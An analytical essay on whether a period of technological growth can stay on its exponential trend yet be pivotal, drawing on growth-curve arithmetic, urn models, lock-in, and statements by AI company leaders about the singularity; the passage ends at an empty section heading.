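# Can a period of rapid technological change be both pivotal and unremarkable on its trend?

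## What it means to be on a trend, and what it means to be pivotal

Many long-run measures of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the computing power that a dollar buys, have grown exponentially for decades, meaning by a roughly constant percentage each year. Forecasters often extend these curves to predict the future. Historians are more inclined to separate ordinary periods from decisive ones, such as the months in which a war breaks out or the years in which a new state writes its constitution, when people's actions seem to settle much of what follows. Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) now say both that technology is following a smooth curve, on which no single moment stands out, and that the world has reached a turning point.

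A growth curve describes a quantity that someone has measured. Calling a period pivotal means comparing what happened with what would have happened if people had acted differently, and nobody can measure that directly.

### Altman's statements of 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has given both descriptions within about a year. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he placed humanity on a "long arc of exponential technological progress". From any point on this arc the future looks vertical and the past looks flat, "but it's one smooth curve". The singularity is the hypothetical stage at which machines design successively better machines until they surpass human intelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965 and the writer Vernor Vinge named it in 1993, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity*.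 Although the word suggests a single point in time, Altman used it for something that "happens bit by bit".

On 25 July 2026, Altman told the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added, "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). On a podcast released on 6 December, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Taken literally, the event he described as under way in July was still to come in December.

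Other heads of AI companies have made similar announcements. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity", and Elon Musk, who wrote "We are in the Singularity". Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential", which names a trend rather than a moment. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, by the University of Sydney academics Riemer and Peter (2026), rejects Altman's use of "singularity". The dispute is hard to settle because neither Altman nor Hassabis named a threshold, as Tom's Hardware observed.

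Without a set threshold, critics supply their own, and these differ in kind. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, looked for an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, and found none. Tom's Hardware instead looked at a quantity, arguing that capability per unit of computing power should climb steeply in an intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves the research that produces better AI. Data could at least refute this kind of claim, but the article's own figures are a poor test of it, since OpenAI's total bill for running its models can rise simply because more people use them.

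Altman leads a company that raises money on the prospects of AI, so these remarks are weak evidence that either description is true. They do show how easily one person can give both descriptions together. Altman doesn't specify here what kind of curve he has in mind, and the kind matters a great deal.

### Three growth curves

Most forecasts in this debate follow one of three curves. Each curve results from a different feedback between a quantity's level and how fast it grows. In the formulas, x₀ is the starting value and t is the time since the start.

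Under exponential growth a quantity grows by a constant percentage per unit of time:

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/D)

The doubling time, D, is constant. A doubling time of ten years means growth of about 7.2 percent a year. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the curve is a straight line.

An S-curve starts out almost exponentially, slows, and levels off at a ceiling K. The usual formula is the logistic one:

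x(t) = K / (1 + ((K − x₀)/x₀) · e^(−rt))

Here r is the growth rate the quantity would have without a ceiling. As x approaches the ceiling K, its percentage growth rate falls toward zero.

Under hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date T:

x(t) = x₀ · T / (T − t)

The table below shows one example of each, all starting at 1 and reaching 2 in year 10. The exponential has a doubling time of ten years, the S-curve has a ceiling of 10 (with r about 0.081), and the hyperbola has its final date in year 20.

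| Year | Exponential | S-curve | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 2.83 | 2.73 | 4.00 |
| 19 | 3.73 | 3.42 | 20.00 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 3.60 | no value |
| 30 | 8.00 | 5.59 | no value |
| 60 | 64.00 | 9.35 | no value |

The three curves stay within about 7 percent of one another for the first ten years. Someone measuring the quantity with that much error could not tell in year 10 which one it was following. By year 19 the hyperbola is more than five times the exponential, and by year 60 the exponential is almost seven times the S-curve.

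### Why an exponential has no knee

People often speak of the "knee" of an exponential, the place where a curve that has crept along the bottom of a chart turns sharply upward. There is no such place. Take an exponential and move along it by some stretch of time s:

x(t + s) = x₀ · 2^((t + s)/D) = 2^(s/D) · x(t)

Moving along an exponential curve in time multiplies it by a constant, which is the same as rescaling the vertical axis. With a doubling time of ten years, the quantity goes from 1 to 32 between year 0 and year 50, and from 1,024 to 32,768 between year 100 and year 150. Dividing the later numbers by 1,024 gives the earlier ones, so an observer can't tell from the shape of the curve which stretch is the present.

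The knee that people see comes from the chart's scale. Suppose somebody plots a century of this growth on a vertical axis just tall enough for the latest value. The curve reaches an eighth of the chart's height thirty years before the final year, whatever that year is. On a chart that ends in 1950, the growth seems to take off around 1920. On a chart of the same series that ends in 2026, it seems to take off around 1996, and the years around 1920 look flat.

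An exponential curve drawn on a chart does bend most sharply at one point, where its slope on the page is about 0.71, but the date of that point depends on the units. If the quantity is a sum of money, and somebody redraws the chart in cents instead of dollars without changing the scale of the axes, the point moves 66 years into the past. Its date therefore reflects the choice of units and doesn't mark a change in the technology.

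The same property explains why some striking statements about exponential growth carry little information. In each doubling time, a quantity grows by as much as it had in its entire earlier history, counted from zero. If the doubling time is ten years, "The last ten years brought as much growth as all the time before them" is true now and was just as true ten or a hundred years ago. The image in Altman's essay is also correct at every point on the curve, because an exponential always looks steep ahead and flat behind. The steepness ahead is therefore no sign that the viewer lives at a special time.

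An exponential curve passes any fixed level on one particular date, and that level may matter for reasons unrelated to the curve. Water that warms at a steady rate starts to boil when it reaches 100 degrees, but its temperature doesn't rise any differently just beforehand. Similarly, if AI ability grows exponentially, there may be one year in which it becomes sufficient to replace a human researcher. If that year is special, the reason is a fact about research rather than the shape of the curve.

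### The special dates of the other two curves

S-curves and hyperbolas do not have this sameness. An S-curve's yearly gain grows until the midpoint, where the quantity reaches half its ceiling, and shrinks after that. The date of the midpoint is the same whatever units we use. In the example, it comes shortly after year 27, when the quantity passes 5.

In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve's rate of change stops rising and starts to fall, or the reverse. The term also has several other meanings. The Miller Center's *The unbearable lightness of foresight*, a commentary on how hard it is to identify historical turning points at the time, notes that the public tends to mean the moment when a trend peaks or hits bottom, while historians and economists mean a major change that separates one era from the next, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. The commentary's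 own mathematical definition is loose, since it has the rate of change switching sign, which happens at a peak or a trough. An exponential growth curve has neither a peak nor an inflection point, because its slope always rises.

A quantity growing hyperbolically would become infinite at a finite date. In the example, the first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five, the one after that two and a half, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something must slow the growth before year 20. Somebody who knew that a quantity was following a hyperbola would therefore know roughly when the pattern had to end, which they couldn't work out from an exponential.

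Altman's phrase "one smooth curve" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because a smooth curve is just one without jumps or corners. All three curves are smooth, including the hyperbola until the date at which it becomes infinite. In the essay, Altman wavers between them. He calls progress exponential, but he also predicts that AI may let researchers do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", and says that the rate of progress would then be "quite different". If progress kept pace with research, a doubling time of ten years would shrink to one year in the first case and one month in the second, so the old exponential would not continue. A gradual change would resemble a hyperbola, while a quick one would produce a visible bend even on a logarithmic chart. Someone who expects this bend can still believe the curve is smooth, but can no longer argue that every moment on it is alike,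 as on an exponential.

### On trend, off trend

A quantity is on trend when its value and growth rate are close to those predicted by a curve fitted to earlier data. An analyst therefore has to choose what to measure and which curve to fit, and the choice of curve can determine whether the quantity counts as on trend. If the quantity in the table stands at 4 in year 15, an analyst who fitted an exponential to the first ten years would have expected 2.83 and will report that the quantity is 41 percent above trend. An analyst who fitted the hyperbola will report that it is on trend. Forecasters who speak of "the trend" without naming a curve usually mean an exponential.

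A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate of a measured series. If the doubling time drops from ten years to five and stays there, the line on a logarithmic chart becomes twice as steep. A one-time jump followed by growth at the old rate is not a break, because it raises the line without changing its slope. Nor is a boom that fades after two years. Hyperbolic growth is harder to classify, because its growth rate rises continuously and no single date marks a break. Even so, any exponential fitted to its past will give forecasts that are too low.

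One series can leave its trend while another stays on it, so the statement "the present is on trend" is incomplete unless the series is specified. Axios argues that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life, because companies would have to redesign their work and governments would have to acquire expertise. During that lag, a capabilities index, which combines an AI model's results on many tests into one score, might climb at twice its old rate while national income grew by its usual two or three percent a year.

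### What makes a period pivotal

A period is pivotal if what people do in it alters the later course of events more than it would in other periods of similar length. The lengths have to be similar because a century offers more opportunities than a week. To judge whether a period is pivotal, we can compare the histories that would follow from the different actions open to people at the time. If those histories are nearly the same, little depended on the choice. If they differ greatly, and by more than the histories open to people in other periods of similar length, the period is pivotal.

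Growth data alone cannot show that a period is pivotal. They cover only the history that happened, but whether a period is pivotal depends on how different history would have been if people had chosen otherwise. Two worlds could have identical charts of computing power even if everything depended on a treaty in one and the treaty made no difference in the other. Telling them apart requires a theory of causes or a comparison with places where people chose differently.

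A period can therefore be important without being pivotal. Axios writes that the world may be entering "the most consequential technological transition in human history". A transition is consequential if life afterwards differs greatly from life before, and pivotal if people's actions could have made life afterwards turn out very differently. An asteroid impact that nobody could prevent would be extremely consequential but not pivotal, because no choice could change the outcome.

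A tipping point is different from a pivotal period. It is a state in which a small push sets off a large, self-sustaining change. Tipping points often make a period pivotal, because a small effort then has a large effect, but not always. Some historians believe that if the archduke had lived, the European alliances of 1914 would have turned another incident into a general war. If so, Europe was at a tipping point, but preventing that one assassination would only have changed the date of the war. A period can also be pivotal without a tipping point. Delegates negotiating a constitution work hard for months, and their choices matter so much because later generations find the result difficult to amend.

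Altman's remarks differ on this point. He announces an arrival with "This is the moment" but says nothing about what anyone's actions could change. In the December interview that Sanders reported, he said that "we are going to need limits" on how fast and how far AI is allowed to improve itself. This implies that decisions taken now matter for the future, but not that they matter more than the decisions of other periods, as the definition requires.

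### The four combinations

Being on trend is a property of a data series, and being pivotal is a property of the choices open to people, so a period can in principle be either, both or neither. Suppose a train travels at a steady 100 kilometres an hour toward a junction, where a signaller decides whether it goes north or south. A chart of its distance against time is a straight line through the junction, even though the signaller's decision determines which city the passengers reach. If the driver later doubles the speed on a stretch with no junctions, the chart bends sharply but the destination stays the same.

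| | Pivotal | Not pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| **On trend** | Growth continues as the fitted curve predicts, while choices made in the period settle something lasting | Growth continues as predicted, and later events would have been much the same whatever people did |
| **Off trend** | The growth rate changes for good, and whether or how it changes depends on what people do | The growth rate changes for good, but would have changed in much the same way whatever people did |

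The main positions differ on which of these cells real periods can occupy. Those who think a period can be both on trend and pivotal need only one convincing case in the upper left. Those who think the present does not stand out put it in the upper right, with most other periods. Those who think a pivotal period must show up as a break in the trend believe the upper left is empty, or becomes empty once enough time has passed.

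The train also shows why this last view is appealing. The line on the chart stays straight only because both tracks allow the same speed. If the southern track ended at buffers, the decision at the junction would show up in the data some kilometres later. Likewise, a choice that leads to stagnation or much faster growth must eventually show up in the growth figures of at least one of the two possible histories, but a choice about who controls a technology, or what they use it for, may never show up there.

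## The case that a period can be both

A technology's growth curve doesn't determine who controls the technology or what they do with it. People who believe a period can be both on trend and pivotal base their case on this. There are at least four ways that choices could matter more than usual while growth stays smooth. Each involves simple arithmetic and rests on an assumption that growth figures can't confirm.

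### Early choices can weigh more

A Pólya urn can start with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this without end. Every draw adds one ball, so a chart of the total is a straight line and no draw stands out on it. Mailler (2023) explains in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* that the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on chance. From this start, every final share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely.

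The first few draws do most of the deciding. The expected final share of red always equals its current share, because the chance of adding a red ball is the current share, and so on average the mix doesn't move. In an evenly split urn of n balls, one red draw therefore raises the expected final share by

(n/2 + 1)/(n + 1) − 1/2 = 1/(2(n + 1))

At 2 balls this is about 17 percentage points, and at 100 balls it is half a point. Someone who could choose the colour of a single ball would have about 34 times as much influence on the first draw as at 100 balls. A red ball on the first draw gives red a 75 percent chance of a lasting majority, while a red ball drawn at 100 balls gives it only a 54 percent chance.

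Technologies usually grow by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, and an urn can too. Mailler describes a version in which each ball splits in two after a random time. The odds for the colours stay the same, and the total grows exponentially apart from some randomness early on. If the number of balls doubles every ten years, later decades contain many more draws, but each draw changes the colour shares less. When an evenly split urn goes from 2 balls to 4, the red share is equally likely to end at 25, 50 or 75 percent. When it goes from 100 balls to 200, the share stays within 3.5 percentage points of one half about two times in three, because most of the hundred draws cancel out.

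The cancelling depends on nobody coordinating the draws. A single authority that chose the colour of every ball could raise the red share from 50 to 75 percent in either decade, by adding 2 red balls to the 2 balls already there in the early decade or 100 red balls to the 100 already there in the later one. So the early decade is special for a person, a firm or a parliament that controls a limited number of draws, but not for humanity acting as one.

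A small change to the rule removes the early draws' lasting effect on the mix. In another of Mailler's urns, drawing the first colour adds two balls of that colour and one of the second, and drawing the second adds three of the first and two of the second. The mix then approaches about 63% first colour and 37% second, whether the urn started with one ball of each colour or with a million of one and a single ball of the other. The total number of balls still grows along a nearly straight line, so it doesn't reveal that the early draws no longer matter.

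The economist Brian Arthur applied similar reasoning to technologies that compete for users. His paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers join it. An event as small as a dog running into the road can decide which side wins. A chart of the number of cars on the island would look the same either way.

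In Arthur's formal model, customers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them have a natural preference for A and half for B, and both technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. Take a customer who would value A at a and B at b if nobody had adopted either, and who gains r from each earlier adopter. This customer chooses A as long as

a + r·n_A > b + r·n_B

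where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters. Once B's lead is larger than (a − b)/r, even the customers who naturally prefer A choose B, and the lead can only grow. This is lock-in, a state that is very hard to leave.

Suppose that either technology takes the whole market once it leads by ten customers. If A is ahead by d customers, its chance of winning is (d + 10)/20. Each new customer shifts that chance by five percentage points until one technology leads by ten, which takes 100 customers on average. Later customers don't change the outcome, though they arrive at the same pace as before. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily reverse the result, and that the winner need not be the better technology.

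Scott Page of the University of Michigan warns against using the urn as the standard example of path dependence, as Arthur and others had. In path dependence, a final outcome depends on the order of early events, but Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, points out that the order of draws makes no difference to the urn. Ten draws that add seven red balls and three black ones leave the same urn in any order. Order does matter in Arthur's model, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* notes. If ten customers prefer A and ten prefer B, and a lead of ten is again enough for lock-in, A gets all twenty customers when its supporters all come first, B gets all twenty when its supporters do, and each gets ten when the two groups alternate.

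Page also distinguishes events that change the next few steps from events that change the long-run result. The discovery of gold in California influenced which parts of the American West filled up first, but settlers might well have moved west anyway. People who believe that early choices matter more have to show that those choices change the long-run result, and for real technologies that takes historical evidence.

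### A smooth cause can have an abrupt effect

Suppose an AI model has to carry out a 100-step task, and one failed step ruins the whole task. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, the task succeeds with probability p^100. A model that gets 97 percent of steps right completes the task 5 percent of the time. At 99 percent it completes the task 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, 90 percent of the time. An improvement of less than three percentage points per step therefore turns a model that nearly always fails at the task into one that usually succeeds.

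The next table shows what this could look like over time, if the chance of a failed step halves every year.

| Year | Chance that a step fails | Chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.0003% |
| 1 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.75% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.38% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.19% | 83% |
| 7 | 0.09% | 91% |

The failure rate falls steadily and exponentially, while the share of tasks completed stays near zero for two years and then rises from 5 to 69 percent over the next three.

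AI researchers have debated this kind of effect. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) reported that on some tests, including multi-digit arithmetic, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain scale, and then did far better. It called these abilities emergent because they could not have been predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argued that the jumps came largely from how researchers scored the tests. Many tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer, so a model adding five-digit numbers had to get every digit right. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the same models improved gradually with scale.

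Each side had a point, because they were describing different series. A model's accuracy on individual digits can rise smoothly while the share of sums it gets right jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a jump in scores need not reflect a sudden change inside the model. But somebody who needs the correct sum can't use an answer with four of its five digits right, so the abrupt series is sometimes the one that matters in practice.

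It is difficult to use this arithmetic to show that a period is pivotal, because it assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody repairs a mistake. A model that notices its own errors can finish long tasks with a much higher failure rate per step, so the rise may come earlier and less steeply.

The other difficulty is that thresholds are common. A task of n steps has an even chance of success when the failure rate per step is about 0.69/n, which is 0.7 percent for 100 steps and 0.07 percent for 1,000. If failures halve every year, the 1,000-step task reaches that point a little over three years after the 100-step task, and the 10-step task reached it a little over three years before. So at any time, some kind of task is going from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. To call one of these transitions pivotal, we need reasons to think both that the task matters more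 than the others and that people's choices around that date have more effect than choices at other times.

### A window can matter when no moment in it does

Some of the events that people fear most from new technology, such as a war that destroys civilisation, are irreversible. Suppose that the chance of such an event is 2 percent a year. The chance that it happens within ten years is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18

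or 18 percent. No single month carries as much as 0.2 percent, and a chart of the yearly risk is flat. Anybody who looked for the decisive moment would not find one, but a risk of 18 percent of losing everything makes for an important decade.

The decade is also pivotal only if people can change the risk. If they halve it to 1 percent a year, the ten-year total falls by almost 9 percentage points, to 9.6 percent. If they halve the risk in a decade when it's only 0.01 percent a year, the total falls by a twentieth of a point. The same proportional cut therefore lowers the ten-year risk by more than 170 times as much in the dangerous decade, even though technology can grow at the same rate in both.

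This argument holds only if the dangerous window eventually closes. If the risk stays at 2 percent a year for good, it adds up to 45 percent over thirty years and 87 percent over a century, but people alive at the start of any decade face the same 18 percent risk over that decade, so no decade stands out from its neighbours. Someone who says that the present is a dangerous window has to explain why the risk was lower before and why it will fall again, for example because defences catch up with a new weapon. The growth curve doesn't explain either change. The 2 percent figure is only an illustration, and real estimates of such risks depend heavily on judgment.

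### A whole era of growth can be exceptional

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, makes a similar point about centuries instead of years. He compares two charts of the same data on the world economy. The first starts in 1950 and looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The second starts in 5000 BC and rises almost vertically in the last couple of centuries. Growth of a few percent a year is normal for anyone alive today but very unusual in the history of civilisation.

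Karnofsky then asks how long it could last. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would have grown by a factor of

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

Karnofsky estimates that the galaxy contains about 5 × 10^69 atoms by dividing a high figure for its mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind. People who set out today could not leave the galaxy within 8,200 years even at the speed of light. The economy 8,200 years from now would therefore have to contain several economies of today's size for every atom within reach.

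Karnofsky concludes that growth at today's rate will end within 10,000 years, which is less time than people have farmed. There can be at most about 82 more centuries like this one, unless growth repeatedly collapses and recovers. So the present century will probably rank among the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time. Faster growth could not last as long. An economy could double every year for about 250 years, or every month for about 20 years.

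This leaves three broad possibilities: growth slows to nothing, accelerates until it meets the limits, or ends in a catastrophe. Karnofsky thinks acceleration would arguably be "right on trend", because growth has sped up over thousands of years. On the chart that starts in 1950, the same acceleration would be an enormous break from the trend.

Some readers replied that wealth doesn't have to consist of matter, since people can keep inventing better things to do with the same atoms. Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, concedes that nobody can rule this out and that the argument "was never meant to be a mathematical proof", but tries to show how far such inventions would have to go. Suppose the best second of a person's life were worth as much as a year of today's world output, and every atom in the galaxy were a person who spent a year in that state. Growth of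 2 percent would reach that level in about 9,150 years. If growth continued for roughly another 1,200 years, each of those people would need a year 20 billion times better still. The calculation counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting it makes the date only a little over a century earlier.

That reply is persuasive about 2 percent growth, but it doesn't show that a fast-growing century is also a pivotal one. Karnofsky sums up a common reaction to the original post as "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?" A limit 8,200 years away is little evidence about this century in particular. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky answers that many more people may live in the next few billion years than in the next few generations, and that things people do today could still matter to them. His example is reducing the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation.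 This may well be true, but it is a separate claim about how long the effects of choices last, and the calculation about atoms does not support it.

*This Can Go On, Pt. 1: The Simmer Scenario* accepts that 2 percent growth must end, but proposes that growth might then fall to between 0.2 and 0.5 percent a year and stay there for 25,000 years, until people reach another galaxy. At 0.2 percent, the economy would double about every 350 years. By a rough guess, an invention as important as the computer would arrive every 500 years, or about 50 times in the whole period. New technologies would keep disrupting what earlier generations had arranged, and no century would be especially important. The post argues only that this future is possible, not that it is likelier than explosive growth.

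Even in that future, today's growth is about ten times what later becomes normal, so Karnofsky's description of the era as exceptional still holds. His argument does not show that choices made in the era will last. Of the four arguments, this one has the firmest arithmetic, but I think it is the least useful for deciding what to do in the next ten years.

### Amodei on smooth progress and urgency

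Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has linked smooth progress to urgency more explicitly than Altman did. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that behind the swings in public opinion "there has been a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". The essay ends, "We have no time to lose." Amodei connects the two by saying that if the exponential continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years, a sentence that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also highlighted. He adds that this "is not certain".

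The urgency comes partly from the smoothness of the trend. When progress is steady, forecasters can estimate when AI will reach a given level and tell governments how long they have. They could not do this if progress came in unpredictable leaps.

Amodei went further in February, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said he was astonished by how few people realise how close that end is, but later said that the exponential will carry on as before. The two statements are consistent only if the "end" is a level of ability, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", rather than a change in the curve. He described models as progressing from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and then to professional work. The scale he cares about ends roughly where human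 ability does, even if models keep improving past that point.

When Patel asked what would happen then, Amodei spoke of "certain distinguished points on the exponential". AI might reach a level at which nuclear deterrence no longer works, or at which one country can break into any computer system that lacks an equally capable defence. He didn't know whether there would be one critical moment, several, or a "critical window" in which one country or coalition had a large military advantage. These are thresholds on a smooth curve, like the 100-step task. He also gave a more ordinary example, AI that operates a computer. Scores on one test of this skill had risen from about 15 percent to 65 to 70 percent in 15 months, but he thought models still had to pass "a point of reliability" before companies could hand over whole jobs.

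Amodei also relies on the importance of early choices. He expects governments to negotiate about the world order once they see what AI can do, and wants democracies to have the stronger position at that point because "the initial conditions matter". When he discusses biological weapons, he adds up the risk over the whole period. In a passage of the essay that Lockwood excerpts in a set of reading notes, he bets that an attack will not come immediately when AI makes one widely possible, but sees a serious risk "across millions of people and a few years of time". The essay's title also reflects something of Karnofsky's long view. Amodei imagines many civilisations that follow the same exponential and face the same test once, when they learn to build thinking machines.

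He calls stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", and suggests that powerful AI was probably inevitable once the transistor was invented. But he thinks people can still affect who gets it first, how carefully they build it and what rules apply. This is a fairly clear example of a period that is both on trend and pivotal, because the technology arrives as expected while people's choices shape its consequences.

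However, Amodei told Patel that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by perhaps 15 to 20 percent, up from 5 percent six months earlier, and that he expected the effect to keep growing. In the essay he writes that extending the exponential "probably underestimates the likely rate of progress". A lasting speed-up of this kind, like the faster research Altman forecasts, would take progress off the exponential that Amodei uses to set his dates. He also has interests at stake, since his company sells the technology and the chip export limits he favours would hold back its Chinese competitors.

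### Does the claim rule anything out?

People who hold this view can call the next five years pivotal whether AI progress stays smooth, leaps ahead, or stalls. Critics may reasonably object that a claim compatible with any path of progress has no content.

Patel made a version of this objection in the interview. Three years earlier, he had kept asking Amodei questions that assumed a decisive moment was two or three years away. That time had since passed, and as far as he could see, AI had simply improved and spread to more uses. If people always predict that the decisive moment is a couple of years away, no one can prove them wrong.

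The objection is partly right. The total can follow the same straight line in an urn where the first draw matters enormously and in one where nothing about the start matters, so no amount of further data on the total would tell them apart. But the claim that early draws matter can still be tested by restarting the urn a few hundred times and comparing the results. A claim that fits every growth curve can still conflict with plenty of other evidence. Nobody can restart the world, so the evidence has to come from smaller cases, such as countries or industries that made different choices at similar times.

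Forecasts with specific dates are of limited help. Amodei told Patel that he was 90 percent confident of a "country of geniuses" within ten years, put the odds of one within one to three years at about even, and found it hard to imagine AI failing to bring in trillions of dollars of revenue before 2030. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly combines smooth progress with large choices. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) describes performance as growing "somewhat predictably" with computing power and data, and says that people will soon have to decide how to shape, direct and share the technology. He predicts that a team of humans and AI will make a Nobel-winning discovery by April 2027, and that AI systems will design their own successors by December 2028.

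These forecasts are specific enough to be proven wrong, which is a strength, but they all concern what AI will be able to do or earn. If every one came true, we would know that the technology had developed as fast as Amodei and Clark expected, but not whether anything people chose in 2026 had made a difference.

Anyone who claims that a period is both on its growth trend and pivotal has to support each part. For the trend, they have to specify a data series, the curve they fit to it and how far the data may stray from the curve before they count it as off trend. To show that the period is pivotal, they have to specify its dates, a comparison period of similar length, the actions open to people and the outcome those actions could change. What else they need depends on their argument.

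| Argument | What its holders must specify | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Early choices weigh more | Which outcome is still open, and why later choices will not undo earlier ones | Places that chose differently end up alike |
| Smooth causes have abrupt effects | Which level matters, and what people can do before it that they can't do afterwards | AI passes that level and the same options stay open |
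| A window adds up | The yearly risk, how far people can lower it, and why it will fall later | The risk stays as high in later periods, or nothing people do affects it |
| The era is exceptional | Why fast growth makes the effects of choices larger or longer-lasting | Choices made in times of fast growth fade as quickly as others |

Amodei's argument about computer chips comes closest to meeting this standard. In another passage that Lockwood quotes, Amodei says China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI very likely falls within those years. His argument includes a window of a few years, an action (refusing to sell chips and the machines that make them) and an outcome (which governments have more bargaining power).

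This claim could turn out wrong in two observable ways. Chinese companies might build equally good AI with fewer or weaker chips. Lockwood believes that one of them, DeepSeek, has already shown that clever methods can make up for a lack of chips, although he agrees with Amodei about the timing. Or the United States might get there first and find that its lead lasts only a few months and wins it no concessions. A chart of the best AI model's abilities could look the same in either case, so testing the claim would require looking at the gap between the two countries and at what their governments agree to.

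## The case that the present does not stand out

In an exponentially growing economy, each doubling adds as much as all earlier growth combined, so every generation lives through most of the growth in history so far. At 3 percent a year, someone who has lived for 70 years has seen the economy grow almost eightfold, and may conclude that rapid growth began in their lifetime.

Computers show the same effect at a higher speed. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, assumes that computing capacity has doubled every 18 months for about fifty years, which makes 33 doublings, or roughly a ten-billion-fold increase. The post points out that exponential growth is very common, so it doesn't make a quantity special. Growth of 60 percent a year makes computing remarkable among technologies, but the rate was the same in 1980, so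 it doesn't distinguish the present from earlier decades.

This argument applies only to the period in which growth has been exponential. An economy that grows by 0.1 percent a year is only 7 percent larger after 70 years, so people in slow-growing societies did not have the impression that they lived at the steep part of the curve. The longer of Karnofsky's two charts suggests that most societies before the last few centuries grew this slowly. The illusion can therefore explain why our grandparents also had that impression, but it can't show that the last few centuries resemble earlier ones.

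### Lists of milestones

The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to show that the acceleration is much older than the modern economy. His chart "Countdown to Singularity", in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), covers major events in the history of life and technology. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, with both axes logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line across millions of years, and the time between events shrinks toward the present.

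The writer Kevin Kelly objected in The Technium that any chart of this kind points to "now". A logarithmic axis of years before the present gives the stretch from 100 years ago to one year ago as much room as that from a million years ago to 10,000 years ago, and it never reaches zero. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years short of the present, so the blogger Kevin Drum extended it. According to a reprint of Kelly's essay in Veneer Magazine, the extended line suggests that the singularity is already happening. If the gaps between major events kept shrinking at this rate, events as important as the invention of the computer would now arrive every few months or more often.

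The choice of events is a further problem, because people remember recent ones better. Suppose that exactly one important event had happened every year throughout history, and that an author's chance of listing an event were inversely proportional to its age. An event from ten years ago would have a one in ten chance of being listed, and an event from a thousand years ago a one in a thousand chance. After an entry that is a million years old, the next would follow on average half a million years later, and after one that is a hundred years old, on average fifty years later. On Kurzweil's axes these gaps would scatter around a straight line, although nothing sped up. An author with the same habits in 1500 would have produced the same chart, ending in 1500.

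Kurzweil also plotted fifteen lists compiled by other people, which counters the criticism that he picked the events to suit his theory. But the lists don't rule out a bias toward recent events, since their compilers all lived at about the same time and probably shared it.

The physicist Theodore Modis has also criticised the curve fitting. He says Kurzweil fails to define terms precisely, check the data carefully or estimate the uncertainties, and treats R² as a mark of quality. R² is the share of the variation in the data that the fitted curve accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. Even the wrong curve can have a very high R². For example, if we fit an exponential to the S-curve from the table of three growth curves, using its values in years 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, R² on the logarithmic scale is 0.998. But the exponential predicts 48 for year 60, when the S-curve has reached only 9.35.

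History may have accelerated, but lists of milestones are poor evidence either way. Anyone who wants to show an acceleration should use quantities that people measured at the time or can reconstruct independently.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) answered Kelly by clarifying the metaphor. The singularity, he wrote, resembles the event horizon around a black hole, which an outside observer can hardly see past, rather than a point of infinity. If so, its date doesn't depend on where a curve seems to reach infinity. But the limit of what forecasters can foresee normally moves later as time passes, and people in 1900 could not foresee what would happen after 1950 either. Kurzweil's horizon can have a date only if something fixes it, and the obvious candidate is the level of human intelligence.

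### Levels that stay where they are

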